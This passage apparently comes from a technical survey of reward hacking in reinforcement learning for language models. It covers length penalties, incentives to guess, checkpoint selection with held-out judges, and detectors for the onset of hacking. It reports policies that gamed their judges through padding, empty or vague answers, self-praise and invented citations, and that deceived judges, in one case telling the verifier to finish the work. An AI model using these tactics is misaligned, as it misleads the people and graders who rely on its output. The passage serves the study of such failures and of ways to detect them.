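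Policies can also learn to earn a bounded reward with very short responses. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes policies trained to decide whether content breaks a rule, with a reward for matching the correct label. Their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and often had no real content before the final "True" or "False". In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a Qwen3 model had to predict which of two research ideas would do better. After more than 23,000 steps, its responses grew very long and its reward dropped. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the required format and an answer, and the reward recovered.

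Both papers call this reward hacking, which is right only if the developers wanted an explanation that a moderator could check, since the reward didn't account for one. If they needed only the label, a policy that gives it in nine tokens without losing accuracy is efficient.

Mathematics has a version of the same problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that rewarding a matching final answer favours guessing an answer and then checking it, because this always scores better than giving up and the reward is the same whether the answer was derived or searched for. This is a conjecture, which the paper doesn't test with a training experiment. If it is right, the policy gets full reward for a correct answer it can't justify, and a tighter bound on the reward would not change that.

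### Penalties for long responses

Length is one of the easiest things for a policy to exploit. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions people show. The scoring ignored synonyms, so extra words could only help, and the model began listing many emotions in each answer. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that model-based rewards also encourage overlong answers in open-ended tasks. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes studies in which policies padded mathematical solutions with correct but needless steps, which raised the reward without improving accuracy.

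The most widely used penalty for reasoning models comes from *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It adds this term to the reward:

- up to 16,384 tokens: 0
- from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens: (16,384 − length) / 4,096
- beyond 20,480 tokens: −1

A correct answer earns +1 and anything else earns −1, which gives these totals:

| Response | Correctness | Length term | Total |
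|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 15,000 tokens | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 20,000 tokens | +1 | −0.88 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, 15,000 tokens | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unfinished at 20,480 tokens | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Every correct answer within the limit still earns a higher reward than every wrong one, so the policy never gains by giving up a correct answer to save tokens. The penalty does not apply to the first 16,384 tokens, so a policy can pad a 3,000-token solution to 16,000 tokens without losing reward.

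The DAPO team wanted to reduce noise in the reward, since a hard cutoff penalizes sound reasoning just for being too long. They added their changes to GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024. Ignoring unfinished responses raised it from 30 to 36 points, a wider upper clipping bound raised it to 38, and the soft length penalty raised it to 41. AIME accuracy doesn't measure reward hacking, however. The first gain also conflicts with the experience of the Skywork team, whose policy learned to leave hard problems unfinished when training ignored unfinished responses.

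Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) goes further and rewards shorter correct answers at any length. It compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response gets λ, and a wrong one gets λ or 0, whichever is lower. In a group of responses ranging from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a correct response gets +0.5 at 2,000 tokens, 0 at 6,000 and −0.5 at 10,000. A wrong response gets 0 at 4,000 tokens and −0.25 at 8,000. The algorithm multiplies this length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward for correctness. If the correctness reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the longest correct response still has a higher total reward than any wrong one as long as the weight is below 2.

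The formula sets no length that counts as short enough. If every response in a group has between 2,000 and 2,010 tokens, the shortest correct one still gets +0.5 and the longest −0.5, so training keeps pushing for shorter responses even when the difference is trivial. The Moonshot team found that the penalty could slow early training, so they introduced it later. They saw performance improve as responses grew, but added the penalty because long reasoning takes a lot of compute and users often dislike it. Their training system also detects repeated passages and stops those responses early, which targets padding more directly than counting tokens does.

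### How much reasoning a policy can lose

NVIDIA's *DLER* (Liu, Dong et al., 2025) used the simplest length penalty, a reward of zero for any response over a fixed limit, to train a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. With ordinary GRPO, responses became shorter but accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling.

They traced part of the loss to the pattern of rewards that the limit created. At the start, nearly half of the prompts earned zero reward on all 16 responses, mostly because every response was too long. The policy therefore learned from the remaining prompts, which were easier and needed less reasoning. Later, all 16 responses were correct and quite short for about 40% of prompts. In runs with this problem, responses settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the 4,000-token limit.

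The team discarded prompts whose responses all earned the same reward, raised the upper clipping bound, and divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. With these changes, the model recovered its accuracy with responses more than 70% shorter. Much of the original reasoning was therefore unnecessary for these problems, and a good part of the accuracy lost under the penalty was due to the rest of the training algorithm. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* changes only the reward and also reports shorter responses with the same or better performance in four settings.

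Both results concern accuracy on problems with known answers. They don't show whether the shorter reasoning is sounder or whether it still explains the answer to a reader. NVIDIA's earlier termination penalty targeted only correct responses that never ended.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) finds that simply combining a length penalty with a correctness reward often lowers performance, partly because the penalty isn't adjusted for the problem's difficulty. If a hard problem needs 10,000 tokens and an easy one needs 500, a per-token penalty is twenty times as large for the hard one.

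### When a penalty rewards guessing

Length penalties can also give guessing a higher expected reward than continuing to work on the problem. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response that exceeds the limit. Suppose a policy is running out of tokens and could guess correctly with probability 0.1, so guessing has an expected reward of 0.1. If it keeps working, it finishes with the correct answer with probability q and otherwise exceeds the limit, for an expected reward of 2q − 1. Continuing is better only if q is above 0.55. If an overlong response earned 0, like a wrong answer, continuing would be better whenever q was above 0.1.

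DAPO's penalty creates a milder version of the same incentive. A wrong guess at 15,000 tokens earns −1 and an unfinished attempt earns −2, so a policy that would otherwise run out of tokens gains a point by guessing, even if the guess is wrong. Guessing is particularly easy in DAPO's training data because every answer is a whole number. The penalty could therefore teach a policy to state answers it hasn't worked out, and an accuracy score would count the correct guesses as successes.

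Groups without a correct answer make this worse. Kimi k1.5's formula separates wrong responses only by length. If a developer combined it with GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would turn even a lightly weighted length term into a full-strength push toward shorter responses on the problems where the policy most needs to explore. The same effect ruined Wang's household agents. DAPO avoids it by discarding groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong.

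A length penalty does nothing against hacks that are already short. The nine-token forecasts and the empty moderation labels would earn the highest possible length reward. Fu and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a penalty for excess length in every PPO run described above, and some of those runs still collapsed. Penalising length only changes which hacks score best, so a policy that can no longer earn points with a long answer may still earn them with confident wording, a favoured format or a flaw in the tests.

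*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every term developers add to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. For example, the penalty in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* requires the reasoning to grow along with the answer, to stop policies from writing long answers with little thought behind them. A policy could meet that requirement by padding its reasoning instead of thinking harder.

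## Choosing the checkpoint with held-out judges

Developers save a checkpoint every 25 or 50 steps and use a held-out judge to score each one on a fixed set of prompts. Unlike a length penalty or a bonus, the judge's score is never part of the reward. Developers keep the checkpoint with the highest score, or stop the run once the score has clearly fallen.

This method assumes that the policy will eventually exploit the training reward, and tries to identify the point where exploitation begins to outweigh real improvement. It did as well as a KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In the 8B runs, peak scores without Rubric Dropout were higher than late scores with it.

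### Why a judge outside training helps

A held-out judge also makes mistakes, but choosing a checkpoint exploits them much less than training would. Choosing among 20 checkpoints draws at most about 4.3 bits of information from the judge (the base-2 logarithm of 20), far too little for a policy to learn the judge's weaknesses, whereas a training judge influences every update. But if both judges share an error, the held-out judge scores the most hacked checkpoint highest.

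In mathematics, a program can replace the held-out judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge as the only reward and no KL penalty. They first fine-tuned the model to occasionally produce empty answers of the kinds that such judges sometimes accept. Every 10 steps, a program that did not affect the reward checked 200 answers. The team tracked the share of answers that followed one of these patterns and were wrong, but that the judge still accepted. They dated the start of hacking to when this share had risen by at least 5 points in two evaluations in a row. Hacking began in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones.

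A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but it exploited the model that judge was fine-tuned from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in only one. A better predictor was how often the starting policy produced a pattern, multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 runs with hacking, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. Developers who know the likely patterns can therefore work out before training which ones to look for at each checkpoint.

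The evidence on whether early stopping beats a KL penalty is mixed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to choose when to stop training Llama2-7B. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers more often than those of a model trained against the same reward model with a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to the penalty restricting how far the policy can improve. But Ackermann and colleagues found that a KL penalty beat early stopping on AlpacaFarm, one of the two datasets in the first paper's comparison. The ranking probably depends on how well each team chose the KL coefficient β and the stopping point.

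### A weak and a strong verifier with the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. The two runs in each domain were otherwise identical, with responses of up to 2,000 tokens and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

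Every 25 steps, the team graded answers to 300 test prompts with a reference panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training verifier, so any difference between the panel's scores and the verifier's came from the graders.

To see what the policy was learning at each stage, the team looked only at criteria that the training verifier marked as met at one checkpoint but not at the one before:

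exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight. If the panel unanimously rejects four, disagrees about one and accepts five, the exploitation rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because it doesn't count the split decision as exploitation.

| Run | Verifier's agreement with the panel | Exploitation rate |
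|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The KL penalty did not prevent this even at ten times DeepSeek's coefficient, although the team didn't compare other weights. Larger policies were no safer, as the exploitation rate in medical runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

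A high exploitation rate alone isn't a reason to stop training. In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 steps, although the panel was already rejecting a large share of the new credits. Part of the later rise in the exploitation rate may come from chance. The policy samples its answers, so a borderline criterion can switch from unmet to met without any learning. Once real improvement slows, these switches make up more of the new credits, and a lenient verifier gets many of them wrong. Chance switches can't explain the whole pattern, however, because the training reward was still rising.

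The panel also makes mistakes. Against pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on a metric that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training verifier scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. Some of the "exploitation" in the strong-verifier runs may therefore be panel error, but the contrast with the weak verifier is much too large for panel error to explain.

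Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical checkpoints on 1,000 prompts from the medical benchmark HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Step | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The weak-verifier run peaked at step 200. The paper reports that the run had lost 25% of its gain by step 450, but the loss calculated from the paper's listed scores is 19%. The training reward did not indicate when to stop, because in every run it was highest at or near the final checkpoint.

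Keeping the checkpoint from step 200 would have avoided a loss of about 1.5 points. But the strong-verifier run was already a point ahead at that step and later reached 31.9%. Checkpoint selection only discards the part of a run in which the policy got worse, so it can't replace the improvement that a better verifier would have produced. The selected checkpoint also isn't free of hacking, because the held-out score keeps rising as long as real improvement outweighs the damage from hacking.

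### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

The Scale AI team proposes a second measure that needs no outside judge, called the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

gap = average log probability per token without the rubric − average log probability per token with the rubric

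If the averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the gap is −0.30. The gap is normally negative, and its size estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with and without the rubric. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as it would with it.

This works because the policy can already follow a rubric it can see. Before training, its answers to the medical questions scored 0.75 with the panel when the rubric was in the prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training should close the gap if it teaches the policy what the rubrics require, but not if it only teaches the policy to satisfy a weak verifier, because those answers don't resemble the ones it writes with the rubric in view. The gap could also shrink if the rubric-guided answers got worse, but their panel scores stayed high throughout the two weak-verifier runs.

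Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. That is less impressive than it looks, since any two measures that climb early in training and then level off will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. With the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing partway through training, and in every run its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. For the medical runs with the weak verifier, the peaks were as follows:

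| Policy size | Panel's peak | Gap's peak |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Step 250 | Step 250 |
| 14B | Step 200 | Step 200 |
| 32B | Step 400 | Step 325 |

Choosing checkpoints by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of panel score on a 100-point scale, while choosing by the training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The difference is small because these policies declined only slightly after their peaks. The gap would help more in runs that collapse, like the GSM8K runs with a judge, but it requires a rubric that describes a good answer.

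### Injecting a known bias and dating the hack

In ordinary runs, nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether a detector was late. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a known bias to the reward:

training reward = clean judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The team trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus for each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and an instruction-following set called VerInstruct. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

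They dated its onset to the first step at which two smoothed measures had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The onsets ranged from step 68, for tone on HealthBench, to step 478, for self-praise on VerInstruct, so a clean held-out score at step 300 does little to rule out reward hacking by step 500.

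Hacking tended to start earlier with features that had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, making it common before the policy begins to exploit the bonus. If they are right, the earliest hacks also look the most like improvement, but six runs are too few to establish this.

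The team then tested whether a language-model agent could find the onset of hacking from the training log. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and training rewards, but not the clean scores or the chosen feature. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what had changed, measured how common the change was at different steps, and narrowed down where it began. The best version found hacking in all six runs, with a total error of 120 steps. One run accounted for 82 of those steps because the hack spread too gradually to have a clear starting point. Simpler monitors, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, missed the hacking in three runs.

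The agent cost about 5 cents per run, which is cheap enough for routine use. But it read complete logs, in which the answers from late in the run made the hack obvious. Developers can use it to choose which checkpoint to go back to, but the experiment doesn't show that it would have detected the hacking in time. All six test runs contained hacking, so the experiment couldn't measure its false alarm rate.

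Developers who find a hack can also repair the reward and continue training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically reads the policy's answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. A judge then applies these penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and better results. Because this judge becomes part of the reward, choosing checkpoints requires a different judge.

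### When the held-out judge prefers the wrong model

The Scale AI panel could expose a careless verifier but not a poor rubric, because it graded with the same rubrics. The team therefore asked the panel models to compare answers from the starting model and the final checkpoint, both with and without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4%. These are the ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

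| Quality | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose with the total number of claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and did not train with rebalanced rubrics.

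The verdict without the rubric also depends on the judges' instructions, which were to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a long one with several errors. This is sensible for medical advice, but judges instructed to favour thoroughness might have rated the trained model higher. The team checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria, not on these overall comparisons.

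This result is worrying for checkpoint selection because the panel's score and the self-internalization gap both peaked near the end of this run. Choosing by either would have picked a model much like the one that the judges without the rubric rated below the starting model. Choosing by HealthBench would have done the same, since its score rose by about 10 points over the run. Yet when the panel models compared answers to HealthBench prompts without a rubric, they preferred the starting model in about 57% of the cases with a clear winner. HealthBench is independent of the training data, but it also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight rewards answers for including something.

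A held-out judge can also share the training judge's biases. When Wang and colleagues rewarded self-praise in training on VerInstruct, the policy's score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, went from 10.3 to 10.5. The policy trained without the bias scored 33.3 on IFBench but only 8.5 on Arena-Hard, so a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have chosen the self-praising model.

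Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found that policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to deceive judges that were not used in training. The gold judge's scores kept rising in the main runs, so choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint would probably have selected one of the last and most deceptive. The team discovered the problem by reading the answers, so it is worth reading a sample of answers from any checkpoint before keeping it.

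### Cost, noisy peaks and reused tests

Using a strong judge to choose checkpoints costs much less than training against it. Grading 300 answers at each of 19 checkpoints with a panel of three judges takes about 17,000 calls, if each call covers a whole rubric. The medical training runs needed about a million calls to the training verifier, for 12,519 prompts with 16 answers each over five passes. Even if each panel call cost 20 times as much as a training call, the panel would add only about a third to the grading bill. Training against all three judges would take about three million panel calls. The Meta and Yale team needed as many GPU nodes to run its reasoning judges during training as to train the policy.

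Developers can save money by evaluating less often, although a hack can spread quickly between checkpoints. In one of the injected-bias runs, the share of answers containing the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, developers might miss this rise, but they would still have a checkpoint from less than 50 steps before it. They lose little by going back to that checkpoint, as long as they can tell the later one is worse.

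Choosing a checkpoint by its held-out score can be difficult because the scores are noisy. In the weak medical run, the panel's score was 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350. The difference is too small to be meaningful, but a rule that keeps the highest score would choose step 350. On HealthBench, that checkpoint scored 28.5%, compared with 29.1% at step 250 and 29.3% at the peak. Choosing it would have lost about half of the 1.5 points that perfect selection could have saved. When scores are this close, the earlier checkpoint is the safer choice because the policy has had less time to exploit the reward.

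Stopping at the first drop is also risky, because the drop may be due to chance. Waiting for two or three low scores in a row takes some extra training but makes a false alarm less likely. Developers also can't rely on the best step from an earlier run. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so their results don't show how much the peak would move with another random seed.

The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be too high. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had a random error of about 1 point, the best score would overstate the true quality by about 1.5 points on average. Developers who choose a checkpoint on a benchmark and report its score on the same benchmark will therefore exaggerate their result. They need separate prompts for choosing and reporting, and preferably separate judges. The bias grows with the number of runs and settings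 they compare on the same prompts.

Tuning the judge on a small set creates the same problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested a judge whose instructions were tuned on 15 code directories. The judge matched human labels exactly 80% of the time on those directories, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

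## Rewards computed from reference answers and expert demonstrations

Questions in law, medicine or chemistry often come with a reference answer but no program that can grade a differently worded one. A language model can do the grading, but policies learn to fool such judges, as they did on GSM8K even though the judge was given the correct answer. Developers can instead compute a reward from the reference answer, by measuring the probability the policy assigns to it after reasoning about the question. If they have expert responses but no single right answer, they can train a critic to distinguish expert responses from the policy's, and reward the policy when the critic mistakes its response for an expert's.

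### The probability of the reference answer

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The policy writes its reasoning, the training program appends the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the policy assigns to that answer given the reasoning. *DARL* (2026) states that such rewards assume a capable model is consistent enough to evaluate its own output.

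Suppose the answer to a word problem is 6, and the policy writes three pieces of reasoning. The advantage is each reward minus the average of the other two, as in VeriFree:

| Reasoning | Probability of "6" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation that ends in 6 | 0.90 | +0.40 |
| Derivation with a slip that ends in 7 | 0.05 | −0.88 |
| "It's probably 6" | 0.95 | +0.48 |

The bare guess earns the highest reward because it makes what comes next easiest to predict. The policy can't see the reference answer while it reasons, so it has to guess well or remember the answer from earlier training. But once the reasoning includes the right answer, the reward is high regardless of how the policy found it.

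Zhou and colleagues prove that if only one wording is correct, VeriFree's expected reward equals that of sampling an answer and giving 1 for an exact match. VeriFree therefore has no judge model that the policy could fool, but like an answer key, it does not measure the quality of the reasoning. It also gives too little reward to correct answers worded differently from the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes this as trading the false positives of model verifiers for the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent answers to the training data helped only slightly.

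The exact form of the reward affects which shortcuts training favours. A policy with no basis for choosing between 4, 6 and 8 could list all three, giving each a probability of about 0.33, or pick one at random. If the reward is the probability itself, both options earn about the same on average. If the reward were the logarithm of the probability, as in one earlier method, listing all three would average −1.1 and picking at random about −3.1, so training would strongly favour hedging.

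VeriFree's update also trains the policy to write the reference answer after its own reasoning. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reasoning concludes that there are 7 apples, but the reference answer is 6. Two earlier methods gave this part of the update full weight, which trains the policy to write 6 after arguing for 7. VeriFree weights this part by the reward, 0.05 in the table, so it reinforces the mismatch only slightly.

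The team used no KL penalty, citing studies in which removing it made little difference, and relied on other measures to keep training stable. They kept only questions with answers shorter than seven tokens and used a larger model to filter out poor questions. Without comparing each response to the others in its group, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, ended more than 3 points lower. Training also became unstable when the program split the reasoning from the answer at a point where the inserted text produced tokens the policy would not have written.

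With these measures, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a model verifier. During the run, the probability of the reference answer correlated with accuracy (0.82). As with the self-internalization gap, a correlation between two rising quantities is weak evidence that one tracks the other, and a multiple-choice score doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning. The 8B run also covered only about 48,000 of 61,000 questions, so the policy had little chance to memorise answers through repetition.

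### Longer reference answers

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so one unexpected word can bring a long answer's score close to zero. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji et al., 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. Suppose a five-token reference answer has four routine tokens, each with probability 0.95, and one token for the key number. If the reasoning leads to the right number, the key token also has probability 0.95, so the product is 0.77 and the average is 0.95. If the reasoning leads to a wrong number, the key token's probability falls to 0.02, which lowers the product to 0.02 but the average only to 0.76.

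Under either formula, a correct answer with an unexpected synonym in place of one routine word would score the same as the wrong number. Averaging therefore reduces the penalty for both paraphrases and errors.

RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. It then discards prompts whose responses all earn similar rewards, using a threshold that follows the recent average spread. This helps keep GRPO from magnifying tiny differences in wording, as it magnified the small bonus for Wang's household agents. The filter also removes many questions whose answers the policy has memorised, because every response to them scores about the same.

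The ablations used Qwen2.5-7B and two benchmarks of science and mathematics questions:

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 41.4% | 37.6% |
| Full RLPR | 55.4% | 56.5% |
| No subtraction | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| No filter | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Likelihood of the whole answer | 33.5% | 34.2% |

Using the likelihood of the whole answer left the model worse than before training. Yu and colleagues attribute this to rare tokens dominating the reward. This explanation fits VeriFree, which used short answers and did not have the same problem. The effect of the subtraction is harder to explain, because subtracting the same number from every reward in a group leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. It can matter only when some results fall below zero and the cutoff makes them equal.

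Yu and colleagues also checked the reward against human judgments. Annotators marked responses to 50 general questions as correct or incorrect, and the team calculated how often a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one. *Checking the Checkers* reports about 90% for RLPR's reward, 61% for a rule and 69% for a trained verifier. But the responses came from a model that had never trained on this reward, and in Lyu and colleagues' runs, this kind of accuracy did not predict exploitation.

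### A scoring model that follows the policy

*NOVER* (2025) is the only one of these three methods that kept a KL penalty, with β = 0.1, or 100 times DeepSeek's coefficient. A separate copy of the policy scores the reference answer by its perplexity, which is low when the answer is easy to predict from the reasoning:

perplexity = exp(average of −log probability per answer token / (1 + log of reasoning length))

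GRPO then uses a reward based on each response's rank within its group. Every 100 steps, the scoring model's weights become 90% of their old value plus 10% of the policy's. After 1,000 steps, the initial weights still contribute about 35%.

The paper adds the reasoning length to correct a bias, but the correction rewards padding. If two pieces of reasoning both give an average loss of 1 nat per answer token, the corrected perplexity is 1.20 after 100 tokens of reasoning and 1.13 after 1,000. The longer one ranks higher even though it predicts the answer no better.

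With only this reward and a format reward, training failed in two ways. Some runs produced ever longer, garbled text. In others the reasoning shrank to a few tokens, such as the name of the academic subject. Updating the scoring model prevented most of this, but responses still occasionally grew out of control. The team also withheld all rewards for badly formatted responses and added an efficiency reward. The efficiency reward counts how many other responses in the group a response beats on both perplexity and length. On their own, these two changes let a run recover, but it kept failing. Training was stable only with all three measures.

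If the ablation runs kept the listed KL coefficient, even a fairly heavy penalty did not prevent either failure. The ablation tracked response length, not a separate score, so it shows that the garbled text disappeared, but not that the reasoning became sounder. The paper also claims more than 200,000 stable steps, which is hard to reconcile with the maximum of 5,000 in its settings.

The scoring model in *NOVER* scores how well a piece of reasoning supports the reference answer, so it is still partly grading its own work, although *NOVER* argues that it isn't because the answer is fixed. A phrase that raises the answer's probability only because of a quirk in the policy's weights would earn reward, and each update makes the scoring model more likely to share the quirk. Reward ensembles have a similar weakness when their members share errors.

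Model judges did worse than NOVER in the same paper. On WebInstruct, a set of questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-7B scored 20.7% before training and 36.6% with NOVER. Training against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with lenient instructions lowered the score to 3.8%, because the policy learned to give vague ideas instead of precise answers. Training against a smaller trained verifier gave a score of 30.0%. That policy sometimes wrote only the opening steps and an instruction for the verifier to finish the calculation, and the verifier solved the problem and gave the policy credit. Gemini also graded the open-ended test answers, but it was a held-out judge for NOVER, which had not trained against it.

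### Critics that compare the policy with experts

A poem or a legal memo has many good versions, so the probability of one reference text is a poor measure of quality. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) instead trains a policy with a critic that learns from expert examples. The critic receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer and is trained to identify the expert's. RL trains both models together.

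An example with a simpler critic, which classifies one response at a time, shows why joint training matters. Suppose 60% of expert responses and 20% of the policy's contain a citation, and the critic receives equal numbers of each. If it uses no other feature, it gives a response with a citation a 75% chance of being the expert's and one without a 33% chance. The policy can then earn more reward by adding citations, real or invented.

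A frozen critic would keep rewarding citations until every response had one. A critic that trains on the policy's new responses would give responses with and without citations the same 50% chance of being an expert's once the policy cited as often as the experts. If the policy went on to cite in 90% of its responses, a citation would lower that chance to 40%. Joint training therefore stops the policy from exaggerating a surface feature, which a fixed KL penalty does only by restraining every change. It doesn't make the citations real unless the critic can check them. The policy must also be able to fool the critic sometimes. If the critic identified every response correctly, all of them would earn the same low reward, and GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from.

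### How a KL penalty can favour answer-only collapse

When there is no reference answer, developers can use the policy's own majority vote. The policy answers each question several times, and every response that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) shows how the policy can end up giving the same answer to every question and earning full reward. Training raises the probability of the most common answer, which makes it more common in the next round. Because the policy uses the same weights for all questions, an answer that is often the most common on some questions also becomes more likely on the rest.

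Ye and colleagues argue that GRPO's KL penalty steers the policy towards this outcome. The penalty adds up a cost for each token:

cost = x − ln x − 1, where x = reference probability / policy probability

If the policy always answers "7", a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.001, the KL penalty is about 5.9, or 0.03 points of reward at the paper's β of 0.005. If the policy instead changes its reasoning so that 500 tokens go from a probability of 0.5 to nearly 1, the penalty is only 0.19 per token but about 97 in total, or 0.48 points. Since the vote depends only on the answer, the policy can reach agreement with a smaller penalty by changing its answer than by changing its reasoning.

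A heavier penalty would not reverse this, because it would block the better reasoning and still allow the collapse. At β = 0.05, it would subtract 0.3 points for the collapsed answer, still less than the 1 point that answer can earn, and 4.8 points for the change in reasoning.

The experiments fit the argument. With majority voting, the KL divergence of the answer tokens rose sharply, and that of the reasoning much more slowly. In runs of ten passes through the data, accuracy fell close to zero while the overall KL divergence stayed low, so a developer who watched only the overall figure would have missed the collapse. But a reward that depends only on the answer would probably change the answer tokens most even without a penalty, and a comparison with β = 0 would show how much the penalty contributes to this effect.

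### Masking the answer

OM-GRPO, the remedy Ye and colleagues propose, still computes the reward from the answers but removes the answer tokens from the reward term of the update, so the policy can reach agreement only by changing its reasoning. The paper's main formula keeps the KL penalty on the answer tokens, but its theoretical analysis masks the penalty on those tokens too.

The method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with the share of responses that gave the same answer. To make that share more reliable, the policy takes pairs of its own solutions as input and generates a short final answer for each pair. Eight responses form 56 ordered pairs, which brings the total to 64 answers without more long reasoning.

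The team trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 3,072 tokens. These are average scores on nine benchmarks:

| Model | Before RL | Majority vote | OM-GRPO | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

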